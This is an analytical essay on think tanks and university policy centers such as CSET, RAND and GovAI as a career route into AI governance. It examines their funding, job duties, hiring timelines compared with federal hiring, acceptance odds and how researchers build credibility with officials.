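# Think tanks and university policy centers as a way into AI governance

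## What policy research organizations do and why they are called a middle route

AI governance is the work of shaping how people develop and use artificial intelligence, through laws, standards, public institutions and AI companies' internal rules. People in the field draft regulation, test AI systems for dangerous abilities, negotiate agreements between countries, and research which of these measures would help.

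Much of the research takes place outside government, in think tanks and university policy centers. Think tanks do research to inform or influence public policy, and university policy centers are research units that write for policymakers. Career advice on AI repeatedly mentions the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, the RAND Corporation, and the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in London. Advisers often recommend research jobs there as a middle route into the field, quicker to enter than government and more credible to officials than a nonprofit that works on technical AI safety. Whether they are right depends partly on what these organizations are, who pays for them and what their staff do.

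### Three types of think tank

Political scientists usually sort American think tanks into three types, which differ mainly in where the money comes from and who picks the questions. A "university without students" employs scholars who set their own research agendas and raise money from foundations, companies and sometimes governments. The Brookings Institution is the standard example. A contract research organization is funded mainly by government contracts, each to answer a narrow policy question. An advocacy organization uses philanthropic money to promote an agenda it already holds, as the Heritage Foundation does on the American right and the Center for American Progress does on the left. Heritage and the Center for American Progress each also have a sister organization with more legal freedom to lobby.

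The think tanks called "universities without students" tend to be the oldest, and their staff have the most academic credentials. In one sample, 53 percent of scholars at think tanks that opened before 1960 held PhDs, compared with 23 percent at those that opened from 1960 to 1980 and 13 percent at those that opened later.

According to *Think tank research*, a profile by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, most think tanks rely on private donations or endowments, some get grants from governments or universities, and a smaller number, such as RAND, do contract research for clients. The source of funding matters for anyone who hopes to influence officials. A contract researcher has less freedom over topics, but a government client has asked the question and is waiting for the answer. A researcher on a foundation grant can choose a topic years before officials care about it, but then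 has to persuade somebody to read the result.

### CSET

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy, a funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $55 million over five years to Georgetown University to launch CSET. The center's founding director was Jason Matheny, who had earlier run IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. In 2021 the same funder added $42 million, which by CSET's account brought total funding to more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025, or at least $14 million a year on average. Dewey Murdick, then the director, said this kind of funding let researchers pursue the most important topics without tying them to short-term project deliverables, a freedom few think tanks have.

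CSET is legally part of Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, so the university receives the grants and its conflict-of-interest rules apply to CSET's staff. CSET's *Funding Policy* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor above $10 million. The lower tiers include Google.org, the Musk Foundation and the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, with smaller sums from Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. The mix may be changing. In the list of 2025 donors in CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), only Google.org and an individual, Craig Falls, gave $1 million or more, and Open Philanthropy does not appear. But that list covers only one year's gifts, so it is weak evidence about the sources of CSET's overall budget.

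The center specializes in data, much of it Chinese. CSET's *Who We Are* counts nearly 60 datasets ready for analysis, and the center also translates foreign documents on AI into English. For a September 2025 report, its analysts examined nearly 3,000 AI-related contracts awarded by the Chinese military and found newer vendors among the winners alongside the traditional state-owned contractors. CSET credits the report with informing congressional oversight of chip exports to China. Other teams study cybersecurity, biotechnology, the AI workforce and AI governance. In the summer of 2025, the center held a closed workshop on automating AI research. CSET's policy is not to lobby or advocate, although its authors may assess which actions would serve American security.

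Helen Toner, who helped found CSET, took over from Murdick as interim executive director on September 2, 2025, according to the center's *Helen Toner Named Interim Executive Director* (2025). By July 2026 her title no longer included "interim". Cara LaPointe became Director of Analysis, the head of the research staff, in the fall of 2025. She had previously been Director of Strategic Assessment at the Department of the Navy, according to HSToday's *Cara LaPointe Takes on Director of Analysis Role*. CSET's *Our Team* listed 49 staff in July 2026, about the same number as in 2021.

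### RAND

RAND is much older and larger. The US Army Air Forces started it just after the Second World War as a research project inside the Douglas Aircraft Company, and in 1948 it became an independent nonprofit corporation. It employs well over a thousand people, has a European subsidiary with an office in Cambridge, England, and works on health, education and policing as well as defense. Federal agencies, above all the Pentagon, supply most of its income. Matheny, CSET's founding director, became RAND's president in 2022.

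AI is therefore one subject among many at RAND. *AI policy and strategy research*, 80,000 Hours' guide to jobs in the field, describes RAND's AI work as covering security, governance and effects on society. For instance, RAND researchers have studied how a company could stop a hostile state from stealing an advanced model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system.

Unlike CSET and GovAI, RAND runs federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), which are US research centers that outside organizations operate under long-term government sponsorship. Federal procurement rules let an agency sponsor an FFRDC when it has a lasting research need that neither its own employees nor ordinary contractors can meet as well. Each agreement lasts up to five years, and the agency reviews its need for the center before renewing it. The center's staff get more access to government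 data than ordinary contractors do, including sensitive and proprietary data. In return, the organization that runs the center must act in the public interest, be free of conflicts of interest, and not use its privileged access to compete with private firms.

RAND operates several FFRDCs, including Project AIR FORCE for the Air Force, the Arroyo Center for the Army and the National Defense Research Institute for the Pentagon's central offices. Their analysts work on questions that the sponsors help choose. Analysts who need to see classified information for their work hold a security clearance, which the government grants after a background investigation. Some of the results are never made public. CSET and GovAI have no standing relationship of this kind with a government department, and in that sense part of RAND is closer to government than either of them.

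RAND also does research outside its federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs), including work on advanced AI, and some of it is funded by philanthropy. Someone who joins a grant-funded AI project there may not have the same sponsor, clearance or access as the RAND analysts who work for the Air Force. FFRDC staff are RAND employees, not civil servants, even when they work closely with officials.

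### GovAI

GovAI is slightly smaller than the other two and the fastest growing of the three. It began in 2016 as a research group at Oxford University. Its director, Ben Garfinkel, recalls in GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) that the most impressive AI systems at the time were more or less toys. GovAI is now an independent nonprofit with its own board and a UK subsidiary, and 2025 was its first full year on its own. That year, its full-time staff grew from about 30 to 40, counting visiting positions, and its research team grew from 11 to 17. Spending almost doubled, to $11.9 million. About 60 percent went on staff, 20 percent on premises and equipment, and the rest on contractors, events and travel.

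In April 2025 GovAI moved its office from Oxford to King's Cross in central London, closer to ministers and civil servants. It also planned to open a second office in Washington in 2026. Its main funders are Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy. At the start of 2026 Garfinkel was Executive Director, Markus Anderljung led policy and research, and Valerie Belu led training.

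GovAI aims both to inform decision-makers and to train people who can fill the shortage of AI expertise in government and elsewhere. Its three-month Seasonal Fellowship took 81 or 74 people in 2025 (the annual report gives both figures), and another 15 held one-year visiting posts as Research Scholars. So more people pass through GovAI each year than work there, unlike at most think tanks.

A 2025 report by Luca Righetti, a GovAI researcher, is a fair example of research in this field. Several AI companies test whether their models could help someone make a biological weapon, but a test score doesn't show how likely an attack is. Righetti built a simple model to estimate the risk from the score, using historical cases, expert estimates and base rates. This gives regulators and companies a number to debate, which they lacked before. He estimated that if AI raised the share of science graduates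 able to synthesize a virus as complex as influenza by ten percentage points, and also gave them workable attack plans, the annual chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 percent to 1.0 percent. That is equivalent to about 12,000 extra expected deaths a year. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, reviewed the report and reached similar central estimates, all with high uncertainty.

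Other GovAI staff compared the cost of building data centers in the United Arab Emirates and the United States, and advised AI companies on their safety policies. Another staff member, Anderljung, served as a vice-chair helping to draft the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models.

The three organizations are also less separate than their profiles suggest. Toner worked at Open Philanthropy. According to CSET's *Helen Toner*, she then studied the Chinese AI industry from Beijing as a GovAI affiliate before joining CSET. She now sits on GovAI's board. Matheny went from CSET to the White House and then to RAND. 80,000 Hours, which recommends all three, names Coefficient Giving as its own main funder. Its recommendation therefore comes from inside a fairly small network, though that doesn't make it wrong.

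### What the jobs consist of

A junior researcher, usually called a research assistant, associate or analyst, gathers material for the organization's research. 80,000 Hours describes analysts who collect data, read academic papers and government documents, and contribute to reports. At organizations that work heavily with data, the job can be closer to statistics. The duties in CSET's job advertisement *Data Research Analyst* include finding and evaluating data sources, preparing the data, drawing inferences from them, reviewing colleagues' code, managing projects, and keeping the data team and the policy analysts in touch.

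Junior research jobs at think tanks can include a lot of administrative work. At the Council on Foreign Relations, a New York think tank with a Washington office, an advertisement for a junior research associate listed scheduling a senior fellow's appointments, booking travel, tracking budgets, running social media accounts and organizing events alongside the research. At some think tanks, junior staff ghostwrite for senior scholars and get no byline, which is a serious drawback for anyone who took the job to build a reputation. But much junior work in government also consists of meeting notes, talking points and logistics for senior people, so the duller think tank work may be decent preparation for it.

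Senior researchers decide what to study and what to conclude, and they also promote the work to policymakers and funders. In September 2026 CSET advertised for someone to run its research on military and security uses of AI. The duties listed in *National Security Applications of AI Research Lead* include setting a research strategy, hiring and managing staff, briefing policymakers and speaking at public events. Although CSET started with $55 million, the lead must also help raise money by writing parts of funding proposals, reporting to funders and meeting prospective ones.

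Many staff do no research. Of the 49 people on CSET's team page, 13 work in finance, personnel, communications, editing, translation or coordination, and three more are software or machine learning engineers. Non-research staff make up a larger share at most think tanks, where researchers are a minority. GovAI is short of non-research staff and planned a trial fellowship track for summer 2026 for people with experience in communications, operations, program management or fundraising.

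Project grants at policy research organizations usually pay for assistants and for the senior people who win the grants, but seldom for anyone in between. Leadership posts generally require experience in government or policy, so junior researchers tend to leave after two or three years for government, graduate school or another policy job. CSET seems to be an exception. Its page lists eight Senior Research Analysts and seven Research Fellows, but only one Research Analyst and three Data Research Analysts, perhaps because long grants let it keep people. GovAI has also begun to offer some of its one-year visitors more permanent posts. This helps people who already work at these organizations but leaves few entry-level openings.

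The word "fellow" is especially confusing. A fellowship usually means a fixed-term, funded position meant to train someone or place them in a field, as in GovAI's three-month program. But a Research Fellow at CSET or GovAI is a regular member of the research staff, and a non-resident fellow is typically a professor or former official who lends their name to the organization for little or no pay.

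### The claim in four premises

The middle route lies between working at a technical alignment nonprofit and working in government. Technical alignment nonprofits research how to make AI systems behave as people intend, and they write mainly for other researchers and for AI companies. Government careers are paid jobs in a government, legislature or public agency, whether permanent, appointed or on loan.

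The distinction between think tanks and technical nonprofits is not sharp. 80,000 Hours lists CSET and RAND as think tanks but puts GovAI among "research nonprofits", along with the Center for AI Safety and Palisade Research. The Center for AI Safety does technical research and advocacy, while Palisade runs experiments on dangerous AI behavior and explains the findings to policymakers. GovAI is a think tank by the definition above, since it does research to inform policy, but an official who meets with all of these groups may classify them differently.

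The case for the middle route rests on four premises:

1. Entry is fast.
2. The work builds credibility with governments.
3. Credibility helps people into public service.
4. Where it does not, outside work can achieve similar ends.

"Fast" here must mean faster than government, and the comparison is valid only if time to hire is measured the same way for both. Time to hire is the number of days from a stated start, such as the job posting or the application deadline, to a stated end, such as the offer or the first day at work. It leaves out the months a candidate may spend on failed applications, which matters because think tank jobs are hard to get.

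Credibility is how ready officials are to seek, believe and act on what a person or organization says. A famous organization can have credibility while a new analyst there has none. Access like that of RAND's FFRDCs and reports that officials use could raise credibility, while a funder that officials distrust could lower it.

The premise about public service is that a think tank job makes someone more likely to enter public service than they would otherwise have been. Examples of people who moved into government do not establish this. 80,000 Hours opens its guide with the story of CSET, whose founding director, Jason Matheny, went on to advise the president on technology and national security. But Matheny had held senior intelligence posts before CSET existed, so his return to government is weak evidence of what a junior job there would do for a newcomer. In its older profile of think tanks,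 80,000 Hours lists as an open question whether they are a good early move for a career in government, compared with joining the civil service directly.

The fourth premise treats the job as a substitute, either because the researcher takes it instead of entering public service or because the work does what public servants would otherwise do. Both can be true of the same researcher. The third and fourth premises are compatible, since a think tank job can be a stepping stone for one person and a substitute for another. Together, however, they make the overall claim hard to refute. If a researcher enters government, the stepping stone worked, and if the researcher never does, a defender can say that the outside work was just as good. The fourth premise therefore needs separate evidence about what outside researchers get done and whether officials could have done it without them.

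## How fast these organizations hire

The same route can be fast or slow depending on whether speed means the time from application to first day at work, the months a candidate spends searching before getting an offer, or the years of study and experience the job requires.

GovAI aims to hire quickly for its entrepreneur-in-residence post, a one-year salaried job with $150,000 in seed funding for people who want to start a new organization in AI governance. It aims to reply to promising candidates within two weeks and to make a final decision within six weeks of the first conversation, though it warns that it cannot answer everyone who gets in touch. This timeline doesn't include the years of work most people need before they are ready to found an organization, or any time they spend on failed applications elsewhere.

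### From the deadline to the first day

The six-week target covers only the time to a decision. GovAI's other programs take much longer when measured to the first day of work. Applications for its summer 2027 fellowships closed on November 22, 2026, and the fellows start on June 7, 2027, 197 days later. The wait for the Washington program was about half as long a year earlier. *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* gives a deadline of March 1 and a start date of June 8, 99 days later. The wait grew because GovAI set the deadline earlier, while the program itself hardly changed.

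Selection is only part of the wait. For GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*, candidates take a paid work test in August, have an interview in September and hear the decision in October. The fellowship starts on January 18, 2027, 11 to 16 weeks after they hear. Selection for GovAI's *Summer Fellowship 2026, Research Track* ran at a similar pace, with work tests in January, interviews in February and decisions in March. The gap before the start helps people who have to give notice, move to London or get a visa. It is harder for people without an income, although GovAI lets candidates request a decision by a particular date if they need one.

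The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank with offices in Washington and London, runs a three-month fellowship on a similar calendar. A notice on a Rutgers University careers site gave a deadline of February 2, 2026, and a start date of June 1, which left 119 days between them. For the next round, IAPS's *AI Policy Fellowship Spring 2027* listed first replies by mid-October, interviews in November, final selection by early December and a start date of February 22.

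The Horizon Fellowship, which pays people to work in US government offices and Washington think tanks, takes even longer. Applications for the 2027 cohort were due on August 30, 2026, and Horizon planned to make most offers within three months, by the end of November, according to *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (Lane-Rwabukwisi, 2026). Fellows then look for a host organization, which nearly all of them find, and typically start work the following summer, about nine months after the application deadline.

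The dates for RAND and CSET are less complete. The clearest RAND example is the *Stanton Nuclear Security Fellows Program*, which is not an AI fellowship. According to RAND, applications were due on February 10, 2025, and the one-year posts begin each September, so the wait from deadline to start was at least 203 days.

CSET set a deadline of July 6, 2026, for several research analyst jobs but gave no decision or start date. Its search for someone to lead research on frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, seems to have been slow. CSET's *Research or Senior Fellow* (2025) invited applications for that role by November 10, 2025. At least eight months later, CSET was still advertising for a Frontier AI Research Lead and reviewing applications as they arrived. CSET may have hired someone who then left, or may have changed the job. Even so, reviewing applications on a rolling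 basis does not necessarily mean filling the post quickly. Both CSET and GovAI were looking for more recruiting staff in 2026, so their hiring may speed up.

Almost all of these dates come from fellowships, where a whole cohort starts on the same day. A staff researcher can start as soon as both sides are ready, so staff hiring may well be faster. That matters for the premise because the usual advice is about research jobs, not only fellowships. But advertisements for staff jobs seldom include a start date, so people outside the organization can't check whether staff hiring is faster.

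The Anthropic Fellows Program, a technical alignment program, had a deadline of April 26, 2026, for a cohort starting on July 20, according to Signpost News. The 85-day gap is shorter than that of any of the policy fellowships above, but one program is limited evidence for a comparison, and Anthropic is an AI company, not a nonprofit.

### The federal clock

The premise holds only if think tanks hire faster than government. The US federal government took an average of 101 days to hire someone in fiscal year 2024, according to *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026) from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency. OPM's target for 2026 and 2027 is 80 days. The average has barely changed in years. *Getting Your Foot in the Door* (Linos, Sciepura and Wall, 2025) cites a figure of 98 days from a 2020 report, more than twice the typical time in the private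 sector.

Federal hiring times are counted from an earlier point than the fellowship times above. Under the definitions in OPM's *Time-to-Hire data*, agencies count from the day a manager confirms the need to fill a job until the new employee's first day. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025), the agency must analyze the job, or confirm an existing analysis, and write an announcement before it posts the vacancy on the government's jobs website. After the application deadline, it checks who is eligible, assesses and ranks the candidates, interviews some of them and makes an offer. If an agency used, say, 30 of the 101 days before its deadline passed, the applicant would wait 71 days from the deadline to the first day of work.

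Agencies do not always measure hiring time consistently. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, took about 103 days to fill its most important occupations in fiscal year 2024, according to its inspector general. But the inspector general also found that GAO was inconsistent about when the hiring process started and left out certain data (Newhouse 2026, *The watchdog gets watched*). A difference of a few days between two employers therefore means very little.

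The table lists the main timelines with the start and end of each clock.

| Post | Clock starts | Clock stops | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovAI entrepreneur-in-residence | First conversation | Decision | 42 (target) | GovAI |
| Anthropic Fellows, July 2026 | Deadline | First day | 85 | Signpost News |
| Horizon Fellowship 2027 | Deadline | Most offers | 92 | Lane-Rwabukwisi |
| GovAI Washington fellowship, summer 2026 | Deadline | First day | 99 | GovAI |
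| US federal government, fiscal 2024 | Manager confirms need | First day | 101 (average) | OPM |
| IAPS fellowship, summer 2026 | Deadline | First day | 119 | Rutgers |
| GovAI fellowships, summer 2027 | Deadline | First day | 197 | GovAI |
| RAND nuclear security fellowship, 2025 | Deadline | First day | 203 or more | RAND |

On these figures, the policy fellowships hire no faster than the federal government does on average, and most are slower, even though the federal figure counts from an earlier point in the hiring process. This is some evidence against the premise that these organizations hire faster than the federal government, at least for people who enter through fellowships.

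The average federal hiring time covers many occupations unrelated to AI policy, so it doesn't settle whether these organizations hire faster than government. Many national security jobs also require a security clearance, which can add months. Classified work at RAND requires one too, so RAND may hire no faster than a government office for those jobs. CSET's advertisement for research analysts has no clearance requirement, so someone comparing that job with one at an intelligence agency could reasonably expect CSET to hire faster.

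The American average is also a poor guide to hiring times in the UK, where government departments run their own recruitment and some posts require security vetting after the offer. A candidate can judge whether GovAI's 197 days in London is slow by comparing it with the time between the closing and start dates of civil service vacancies.

### The odds of getting an offer

Time to hire leaves out failed applications, and at think tanks most applications fail.

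In 2025 GovAI received 18,000 applications and hosted 81 seasonal fellows, or about one fellow for every 220 applications. The director gives a lower count of 74 fellows, which would make it one for every 243. In 2024 GovAI received 9,700 applications. It must have hosted 36 fellows that year, since 81 was a 125 percent increase, so the ratio was about one for every 270. The number of places grew faster than the number of applications.

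These ratios overstate how hard it is for any one person to get in, because they count applications rather than people. GovAI ran three cohorts in 2025, and the same person could apply more than once. If everyone had applied twice, there would have been 9,000 applicants, and each person's odds would have been one in 111. The applications and the fellows also come from slightly different periods. Fellows who started in January 2025 had presumably applied in 2024, and some people who applied in 2025 were hoping to start in 2026.

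IAPS (2025), which counts applicants instead, chose 29 fellows from more than 5,600, or about one in 193, so the GovAI ratio is not just a result of how GovAI counts. IAPS expects to take up to 45 fellows in spring 2027, which will improve the odds if the number of applicants stays the same. RAND and Horizon do not seem to publish comparable totals.

Policy programs elsewhere are less crowded. The Harris School of Public Policy (2026) at the University of Chicago picked 15 fellows from nearly 800 applicants for a new program, or just under 2 percent. A program on AI and nuclear weapons that admits only mid-career security practitioners accepted about one in four. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Meet the Andrew Carnegie AI-Nuclear Policy Accelerator Inaugural Cohort* (2026) lists 26 members, chosen from over 100 applicants. The narrower entry requirements probably kept most people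 from applying.

GovAI has no formal degree requirement and accepts applications from all over the world, so many applicants may have little chance. A well-prepared candidate's odds are therefore likely to be much better than the average of one in 220. Suppose a strong candidate has a one-in-ten chance in each round and enters six rounds in a year, roughly as many as GovAI and IAPS now run between them. If the results were independent, her chance of at least one offer would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. At the average rate of one in 220, it would be under 3 percent.

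The results are probably correlated. GovAI and IAPS look for similar qualities, so a weakness that leads to one rejection is likely to lead to another. If so, applying repeatedly helps less than the formula implies.

Candidates also lose time waiting for rounds to open. GovAI's *Research Scholar* (2026), a listing for a one-year post, appeared on a job board on July 21, 2026, and Fundit's *GovAI Research Scholar* gave the deadline as August 16. Someone who first heard of the job in September had missed the deadline, and in November GovAI's opportunities page had no date for another round.

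Horizon also runs a Career Accelerator, which is open to mid-career professionals who need money and contacts to get through a transition of 3 to 12 months into AI policy, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). The program takes other kinds of participants too, so that range is not an estimate of the average search, but it suggests that Horizon considers a search of several months normal.

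Applicants lose fairly little when they are rejected. For GovAI's seasonal fellowships, they first submit a written application, and those who pass take an automated reasoning test of about 20 minutes. GovAI pays applicants for the longer work test. IAPS planned to answer its spring applicants by mid-October, four months before the start date. People can therefore keep applying while they hold another job, which makes a long search much easier to bear.

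Finding a government job can also take a long time. *Federal Workforce Cuts Beating Administration Goals; Agencies to Review Senior Executive Staffing* (FEDmanager) reports that about 68,000 people joined the federal workforce in 2025 while 317,000 left. A hiring freeze covered many civilian posts for much of that year, so candidates who would have completed the hiring process in 101 days may have found nothing to apply for. The market may have improved since. *OPM tells agencies to put tech recruiting at the center of staffing plans* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that in August 2026 OPM set a goal for early-career workers to make up at least a third of external hires.

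Even in that bad year the government hired 68,000 people, far more than GovAI and IAPS did, but few of those jobs can have involved AI policy. A proper comparison of search times would require the number of applicants for each federal AI policy job. Without those figures, the claim that a think tank offer comes sooner than a government offer is plausible for 2025 but unproven in general.

### Years of preparation

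Formal requirements vary a good deal between think tanks. CSET asks its research analysts for a bachelor's degree and at least two years' experience in research and policy analysis. It asks its frontier AI lead for a graduate degree and more experience. According to the copy of the ad on the job board ExecSearches, a Research Fellow needs at least three years in research and policy analysis. A Senior Fellow needs five years in senior public service roles or ten in the private sector. People can therefore join CSET at a senior level from government, whereas career advice usually describes moving from think tanks into government.

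University centers often recruit from academia. Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation (CISAC) offers its fellowships to doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and junior faculty. RAND's nuclear security fellowship is for much the same group. A person with only a bachelor's degree would need years of further study before applying to either.

GovAI's formal requirements are looser. Its Washington fellowship is open to promising undergraduates, and its Research Scholar post has no educational requirements. But according to GovAI's *Research Scholar*, the most promising candidates typically have a graduate degree or relevant professional experience.

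IAPS accepts students, but they compete for places with people who have had long careers. Of the 28 fellows listed in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, three appear to be undergraduates. At least nine had already worked for a government or served in its armed forces, including Yvette Bourcicot, a former senior civilian official in the US Army with more than two decades of experience. Several had done another fellowship first. Calvin Duff, for instance, spent ten years in the British Foreign Office and then completed a GovAI winter fellowship before joining IAPS.

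Government may be quicker in this sense. US agencies generally cannot set minimum education requirements except for scientific, technical or professional posts that need them, according to the Congressional Research Service. Applicants still have to show that they can do the work. A recent graduate might qualify for a junior federal job before having the two years that CSET requires.

Most federal jobs are open only to US citizens. GovAI accepts applicants from anywhere and can sponsor British visas. CSET and GovAI's Washington fellowship do not sponsor visas, but they accept anyone who already has the right to work in the United States. A foreign graduate with a work permit can therefore start at a Washington think tank years before becoming eligible for most federal jobs. For these graduates, think tanks are clearly the faster route, because of eligibility rules rather than how quickly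 applications are processed.

### Short contracts and the next search

Many of these posts are short. Fellowships at GovAI and IAPS last three months. GovAI gives Research Scholars a 12-month contract that it does not renew, although they may apply for longer-term posts there. Research Fellows get two years, which may be renewed. Horizon funds its fellows for one or two years, according to another Rutgers notice.

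RAND's Technology and Security Policy Fellowship falls in between, and its advertised length varies. One notice titled *Technology and Security Policy Fellows*, on an effective altruism opportunities site, gives a typical term of six months, with possible renewals up to three years. Another notice with the same title gives one year, with up to two more.

People on short contracts sometimes have to apply for their next job before the current one starts. GovAI's summer 2027 fellowship runs from June 7 to August 27, less than half as long as the 197 days between its application deadline and its start. Among the policy fellowships above, the shortest gap between deadline and first day is 99 days. To go straight into a job with that gap, a GovAI fellow would have to apply by late May, before her fellowship starts and she has any work from it to show. If she waited until August to apply, she would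 be out of work until about November.

Research Scholars have more time. If their next employer takes 99 to 197 days to hire, they need to apply between the sixth and ninth months of their year. That still gives them only about half a year to produce work worth including in an application, and applying then takes time away from their research.

Extensions give fellows more time to find their next job. More than half of the fellows in IAPS's last cohort stayed on for another 4 to 12 weeks, and IAPS gives some fellows financial help with the transition afterwards. Research Fellows whose contracts GovAI renews don't need to start looking right away.

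However, someone who did a seasonal fellowship, a year as a Research Scholar and one contract as a Research Fellow would go through three selection processes for three and a quarter years of work. A permanent civil servant could work for the same period after going through only one. The later rounds may be easier because GovAI already knows the candidate's work, but it cannot keep everyone. In 2025, it supported 15 scholars and offered Research Fellow posts to three former scholars.

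## What credibility with governments consists of

A researcher who spends three years on short contracts may still end up better placed than someone who went straight into the civil service, if officials become more willing to listen to her. The second premise assumes that they will. Officials can have several reasons to listen to an outsider. They may think she knows the subject, or believe that nobody is paying her to reach a particular conclusion. They may know and trust her personally. Or her proposals may fit their powers and deadlines, because she understands how their office makes decisions. A think tank job builds these kinds of credibility at different speeds, and she can't take all of them with her when she leaves.

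### Recognized expertise

Outside analysts become known as experts mainly by publishing under their own names. A few good policy papers can be enough, particularly if they contain something new, and analysts can turn them into newspaper articles to reach a wider audience. This can happen fairly fast in a young field such as compute governance, the study of how governments could regulate AI through the chips it runs on. Nobody has decades of experience in it, so a few years of study may be enough to make someone a leading expert. A three-month fellow probably has time for one paper.

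Publications can lead to briefings and sometimes to testimony. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a senior information scientist at RAND, said he had shared a plan for licensing advanced AI with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, according to Politico's investigation *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. In September he testified before a Senate subcommittee on the dangers of AI. Senator Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had underscored his fright about the technology. But Alstott had already worked in the Biden White House, so his job at RAND can't explain all of that access.

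Few think tank researchers testified at the Senate's Oversight of AI hearings in 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) lists the witnesses, at least seven of whom came from technology companies, including OpenAI, IBM and Microsoft. Several others were professors. Helen Toner of CSET also testified, but the paper classifies her as an academic formerly in the technology industry. She had sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, and the hearing was about insiders' perspectives on AI companies, so the senators may have invited her more for her time at OpenAI than for her work at CSET.

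Think tank scholars were more common at House hearings in 2025. According to Akin Gump's *AI Hearings* (2025), Republicans called three witnesses to a September hearing on whether federal law should override state AI laws: Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, David Bray of the Stimson Center, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas. All three argued that it should. In May, Thierer was listed as a witness at another House hearing alongside the US Chamber of Commerce, and a witness called by the Democrats was due to defend state regulation, according to the R Street Institute's *Pro-industry witnesses warn against regulatory 'squeeze' on AI innovation*. MeriTalk reported that Nicol Turner Lee, a senior fellow at Brookings, testified at a third hearing beside the head of an electronics trade association.

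These are single hearings, so they can't show how often think tank staff testify, but they do show that committees choose witnesses partly for what they are likely to say. An invitation is therefore a sign that one party finds the witness useful, not necessarily that Congress respects her expertise.

There seems to be no public survey of how much congressional staff trust CSET, RAND or GovAI, and no count of AI witnesses before the British Parliament by type of employer. Either would test the premise much better than a handful of hearings can.

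### Perceived independence

With officials, a think tank's main advantage over a lobbyist is that it seems to have no client. In *Think Tanks, Public Policy, and the Politics of Expertise* (2004), the political scientist Andrew Rich argued that this advantage had been shrinking for decades. As think tanks multiplied, many of them adopted openly ideological missions and marketed their work aggressively, and policymakers came to see experts as one more kind of advocate. If Rich is right, officials will view a new analyst with some suspicion because of what other think tanks have done.

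In *Think Tanks in America* (2012), the sociologist Thomas Medvetz explained why the problem is hard to fix. Think tanks operate between universities, politics, business and the media. They need scholarly credentials to avoid looking like lobbyists, and political contacts to be more useful than professors. They also need donors and press coverage. Too much of one tends to damage the others. For example, a think tank with excellent access to one party looks less scholarly to the other party.

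Daniel Drezner, a political scientist, argued in *The Ideas Industry* (2017) that falling trust in institutions, political polarization and the growing wealth of donors favor people who promote one big idea over people who criticize ideas. An AI researcher with a careful, hedged paper may therefore lose attention to someone with a simpler message and a rich backer.

The three books cover think tanks in general and predate most current work on AI policy, but Medvetz's account fits CSET and RAND well. CSET can cite its affiliation with Georgetown, and RAND its long government sponsorship, yet both have relied on private philanthropy for work on AI.

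A researcher gets most of her perceived independence from her employer's funding and rules. She has it from her first day and loses it if she leaves for an AI company.

### Personal trust

Politicians have no time to become experts on everything they vote on, so they rely heavily on people they trust, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI policy in the US government*. That trust depends partly on knowledge and partly on being likable. Outside advisers earn it slowly, by answering questions well, keeping confidences and being pleasant to deal with.

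Think tanks run seminars for congressional staff, private roundtables and public events, and a junior employee who organizes them meets people from across the government. A junior aide in Congress may spend that time answering constituents' mail. Without a job that involves organizing such events, meeting people takes more deliberate effort. 80,000 Hours says that 20 to 30 informal conversations aren't unusual for someone trying to enter a new part of the Washington policy world.

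A senior sponsor can greatly shorten the process. When Jason Matheny left CSET for the Biden White House in 2021, he brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help with AI policy. Buchanan stayed on Georgetown's payroll and the government reimbursed the university, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). Matheny already knew Buchanan's work, so Buchanan did not have to win a stranger's trust. But Buchanan was a professor who led a research program. A research assistant whose boss enters government can hope for a recommendation and occasionally a job, but probably not one at that level.

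### Knowledge of how decisions are made

Drezner, who has held part-time think tank posts, writes that he can't recall ever knowing more than his think tank colleagues about where an issue stood in Washington. He attributes this to the gossip they pick up by being there. Someone who wants an agency to act has to know whether it has the legal authority, when in the budget cycle it can act, who will object, and what happened the last time somebody tried.

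Dean Ball, who worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy under Trump, told Statecraft that the office has no formal power and controls no budget. An analyst who didn't know this might write an excellent paper urging the office to impose a rule, which it has no authority to do.

Think tank analysts take years to learn these things, and government employees probably learn them faster. 80,000 Hours says that time in any part of government, including a campaign or a state legislature, gives people institutional knowledge and a network that are hard to build any other way. A think tank job is therefore second-best preparation for this part of credibility. The knowledge also goes out of date when departments reorganize or a new president takes office.

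### What the researcher keeps

A researcher who changes jobs keeps her publications, her relationships with officials and what she knows about procedure, but she loses her old employer's name and access.

Matheny's reputation followed him to RAND. Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Fellowships and Research* (2023) records a $5.5 million gift from Open Philanthropy to RAND, to be spent at Matheny's discretion. Another $10.5 million followed that October on the same terms, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023). Open Philanthropy later gave a further $2.5 million, citing his earlier work in government and at CSET. These judgments came from a funder rather than from officials, but they show that someone with a long record can bring credibility to an organization as well as gain it from one.

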